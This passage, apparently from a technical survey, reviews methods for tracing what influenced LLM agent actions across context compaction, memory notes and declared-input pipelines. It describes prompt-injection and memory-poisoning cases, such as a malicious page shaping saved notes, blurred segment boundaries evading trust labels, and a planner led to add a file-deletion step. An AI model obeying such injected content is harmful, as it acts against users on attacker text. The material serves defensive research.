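Summaries also obscure who wrote what. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the runtime inserted the model-written summary as a user message. A backward query that treated user messages as original sources would stop at the summary and attribute its content to the user, even if that content came from a web page.

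No analysis of the text can fully fix this. Fei and colleagues prove that a program given only text can distinguish a forged record from a genuine one only as far as their texts differ. They therefore attach a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and keep it word for word through compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but the program that authorizes actions reads only the tagged messages. A tracer could use the same tags to separate the user's words from the summary's, but it would need a similar record for web pages and files.

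### Memory between sessions

A new session starts without the old conversation unless the user resumes a saved one. But much of the earlier work can still reach it through project files and memory notes. Some runtimes let the user write these notes, while others write them automatically. Codex, for example, has what Barbaste and colleagues call an "agent-maintained cross-session memory pipeline". In some runtimes, the agent can also edit the project instruction file that the next session loads.

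If the notes are in a local file, the kernel's log records the write and the later read, so an ordinary provenance graph contains the path between sessions. But the file is a single node, so if every session reads the memory file at the start and updates it at the end, each session depends on all the earlier ones, as with the shell history file that King and Chen described.

This can cancel the benefit of shorter sessions. If the ten 100-round processes from the earlier example share a memory file in this way, every output has a path from every earlier input. The number of input-output pairs then rises from 50,500 to 500,500, the same as in a single long process.

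The tracer therefore needs to record the sources of each note separately. NeuroTaint, the log analyzer by Cai and colleagues, records a note's sources and restores that record when an agent retrieves the note. Few systems do this. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found little integration of memory histories with tracing between agents, and no benchmark that tests a complete provenance chain.

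A record of who wrote a note doesn't show what influenced it. Suppose an agent reads a malicious page on Monday and saves a summary, which another session uses on Thursday. The agent's digital signature on the summary would be valid, but it wouldn't show that the content came from the page. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) links each new memory to the retrieved entries that influenced it and weights each link. A second model can estimate the weights, or the system can derive them from the model's attention. A memory counts as untrusted if a chain of links above some threshold leads back to an outside source.

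The threshold is hard to set for long chains. Ouyang and Hou model a judge whose weights start at 0.9 and fall by 30% at each step, so the first five are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the first four links and cut the fifth, so the tracer would lose the original source. They recommend a threshold of 0.10 or lower for chains of five steps. A lower threshold also keeps more weak links, some of which will be false.

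In scripted tests with no calls to a real model, MemLineage blocked all three kinds of memory attack, while signatures alone blocked one. The tests show that the rule works when the weights are reasonable, but they don't measure how well a model would estimate those weights in a long-running agent.

### Session-level and item-level labels

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to label an agent's memories. Each label has two parts, trust and secrecy. Suppose a session contains a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an excerpt from a website (untrusted and public). Session-level labeling gives every memory from the session the most restrictive combination, untrusted and secret. Even a note that the user prefers short replies gets this label.

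Zou and colleagues call session-level labeling sound, because it never misses an influence, but unusable, because it produces so many false ones. This is the conservative rule again, with the session as the unit. Their alternative labels each memory in five steps:

1. Divide the conversation into segments with known sources.
2. Extract possible memories.
3. Find the segments that support each memory.
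4. Search for the least restrictive label that still supports the memory.
5. Keep all such labels if there are several and none is less restrictive than the others.

The preference would then stay trusted and public, whatever else the session contained. But this depends on the first step. If an attacker writes text that blurs the boundary between a trusted and an untrusted segment, a memory may get a label that omits its untrusted source. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which session-level labeling avoids. They accept it partly because AgentKernel separately limits what each tool can do. Someone deciding which changes to undo has no such additional safeguard.

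Even correct segments might not be enough, because a source can support a memory without having caused it. If a trusted file contains the same server address as a malicious page, the file supports the resulting memory even when the agent copied the address from the page. A search for the least restrictive label could then omit the page. *AgentKernel* presents a design without experiments, so it is unclear how often either error would occur.

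### A short recorded path is not proof of influence

A tracer also can't ignore an input just because it is old, since a memory note that the agent saves at step 6 and retrieves at step 24 connects the two steps directly. Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, measured how common such shortcuts are. They ran four models on 15 tasks with six planted attacks each, for 360 runs. They then studied 454 pairs, each consisting of malicious text that the agent read and a later sensitive action, such as sending an email.

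For each pair, they counted the steps between the text and the action. They compared this count with the shortest path between the two in a graph that also links a saved note to its later retrieval, an identifier to a later call that uses it, a tool call to its result, and the calls in one model reply to each other. The path was shorter than the step count in 96.9% of the pairs, with a median difference of nine steps.

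That percentage partly reflects how they built the graph. It includes every link between consecutive steps as well as the recorded links, so the graph distance can never exceed the step count, and one shortcut is enough to make it shorter. Without the links between calls and their results, 91.0% of pairs were still closer in the graph than by step count, but the median difference fell to three. In a separate set of banking tasks, which had much shorter runs and no saved notes, the figure was 33.8%.

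Hossain and Haldar tested whether attacks with larger differences succeeded more often, as you might expect if a recorded path showed that the text had influenced the action. In the 274 pairs from two OpenAI models, they found no statistically significant association (*p* = 0.088) after controlling for the number of steps, the type of attack and the model. Each additional step reduced the odds of success by about 10%.

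The results from the two Claude models are even clearer evidence. All 180 of their pairs had a shorter recorded path. The malicious text had a route to the sensitive action in these runs, but the attacks succeeded in only one of the 180.

A path can exist without any influence for two reasons. A recorded retrieval means that a note entered the context, but the note may not have affected the model's output. The shortest path may also include links that record only the order of steps, which the conservative rule treats as dependence. Recorded paths are therefore useful for choosing which dependencies to test, but they don't replace the tests.

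### Declaring inputs before a step runs

All the methods so far start from a model that has already seen a large context and try to work out what a step used. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) instead describes execution lineage, in which each step declares its inputs in advance and receives only those. Its output is a saved document that later steps can declare as an input.

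The runtime gives each step *v* an identity

*k*(*v*) = *h*(σ(*v*), *x*(*v*), { *k*(*u*) : *u* is a direct predecessor of *v* })

where σ(*v*) is the step's specification, *x*(*v*) is a hash (a digital fingerprint) of its inputs, and *h* combines everything into one value. If an input changes, so does the identity of every step that depends on it, directly or through other steps. The runtime reruns those steps and reuses the saved results of the rest.

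In the seven-step session, the step that writes `client.py` would declare the page and `config.yaml`, the spelling correction would declare `README.md`, and the deletion would declare the test output. The rule then implies four pairs, all real. A forward query from the page returns `client.py`, `report.txt` and the deletion, and omits the spelling correction, without replaying the model. An input that a step declares but doesn't use would still create a false dependency.

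Rosen and Rosen tested this with a memo about expanding a health system's remote care. In one task, new material about recruiting staff arrived, but the memo didn't depend on it. In the other, the criteria for the memo's recommendation changed. They compared their system with an ordinary update by a model, both with and without a description of what had changed. They ran each condition three times with GPT-5.2.

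| Measure | Ordinary update | Update with change described | Declared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting material: memo left unchanged | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Recruiting material: irrelevant content entered memo | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Recruiting material: average time | 33.5 s | 55.0 s | 7.9 s |
| New criteria: memo reflected them | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New criteria: consistency with other documents | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
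| New criteria: average time | 38.7 s | 31.1 s | 73.6 s |

The first task shows that telling a model what changed doesn't stop it from rewriting work that should stay the same. But only the system with declared inputs also received the dependency graph and a plan of what to rerun. It left the memo alone because somebody had already specified that the memo didn't depend on recruiting. The experiment therefore tests how useful a correct graph is, not how hard it is to write one. Rosen and Rosen describe it as a small, controlled study and say that mistakes in the graph would reduce the advantage.

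If someone forgets to declare an input, the step runs without it. If nobody declares `README.md` as an input to `client.py`, for example, the client won't follow the retry rule, but the graph will correctly show that the file had no influence. In an ordinary agent's graph, a missing link hides an influence that did occur. This advantage holds only if the runtime enforces the declarations, because a step with an unrestricted shell could open `README.md` anyway.

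The larger drawback is reduced flexibility. In the original session, the agent noticed a spelling mistake while reading `README.md` for another purpose, and nobody would have planned a step for that. In debugging, too, an error message at step 40 may be understandable only with information from step 3. Rosen and Rosen accept that open-ended exploration may still work better in an ordinary loop. They expect the most benefit for work that people revise repeatedly, such as research briefs and compliance reviews.

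The loss may be small for many steps. In the tests by Kashmira and colleagues, agents with a shortened history usually did at least as well as agents with the full history. But their method selected what to keep as the agent worked, which is easier than declaring every input beforehand.

A runtime could also let a step request another input while it runs and record the request as a new link. HyMem's isolated reasoning sessions can already request more evidence in this way. The step would regain some access to the history, and the graph would show what it read.

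Neither approach removes the control dependencies if an agent chooses the steps. Rosen and Rosen don't let the model decide which steps exist. If a planning agent with the whole history in its context made that decision, the malicious page could lead it to add a step that deletes a file, even if that step declared only the test output as its input. The tracer would have to record the planner's decision as another input to the step, and that decision may depend on everything the planner has read.
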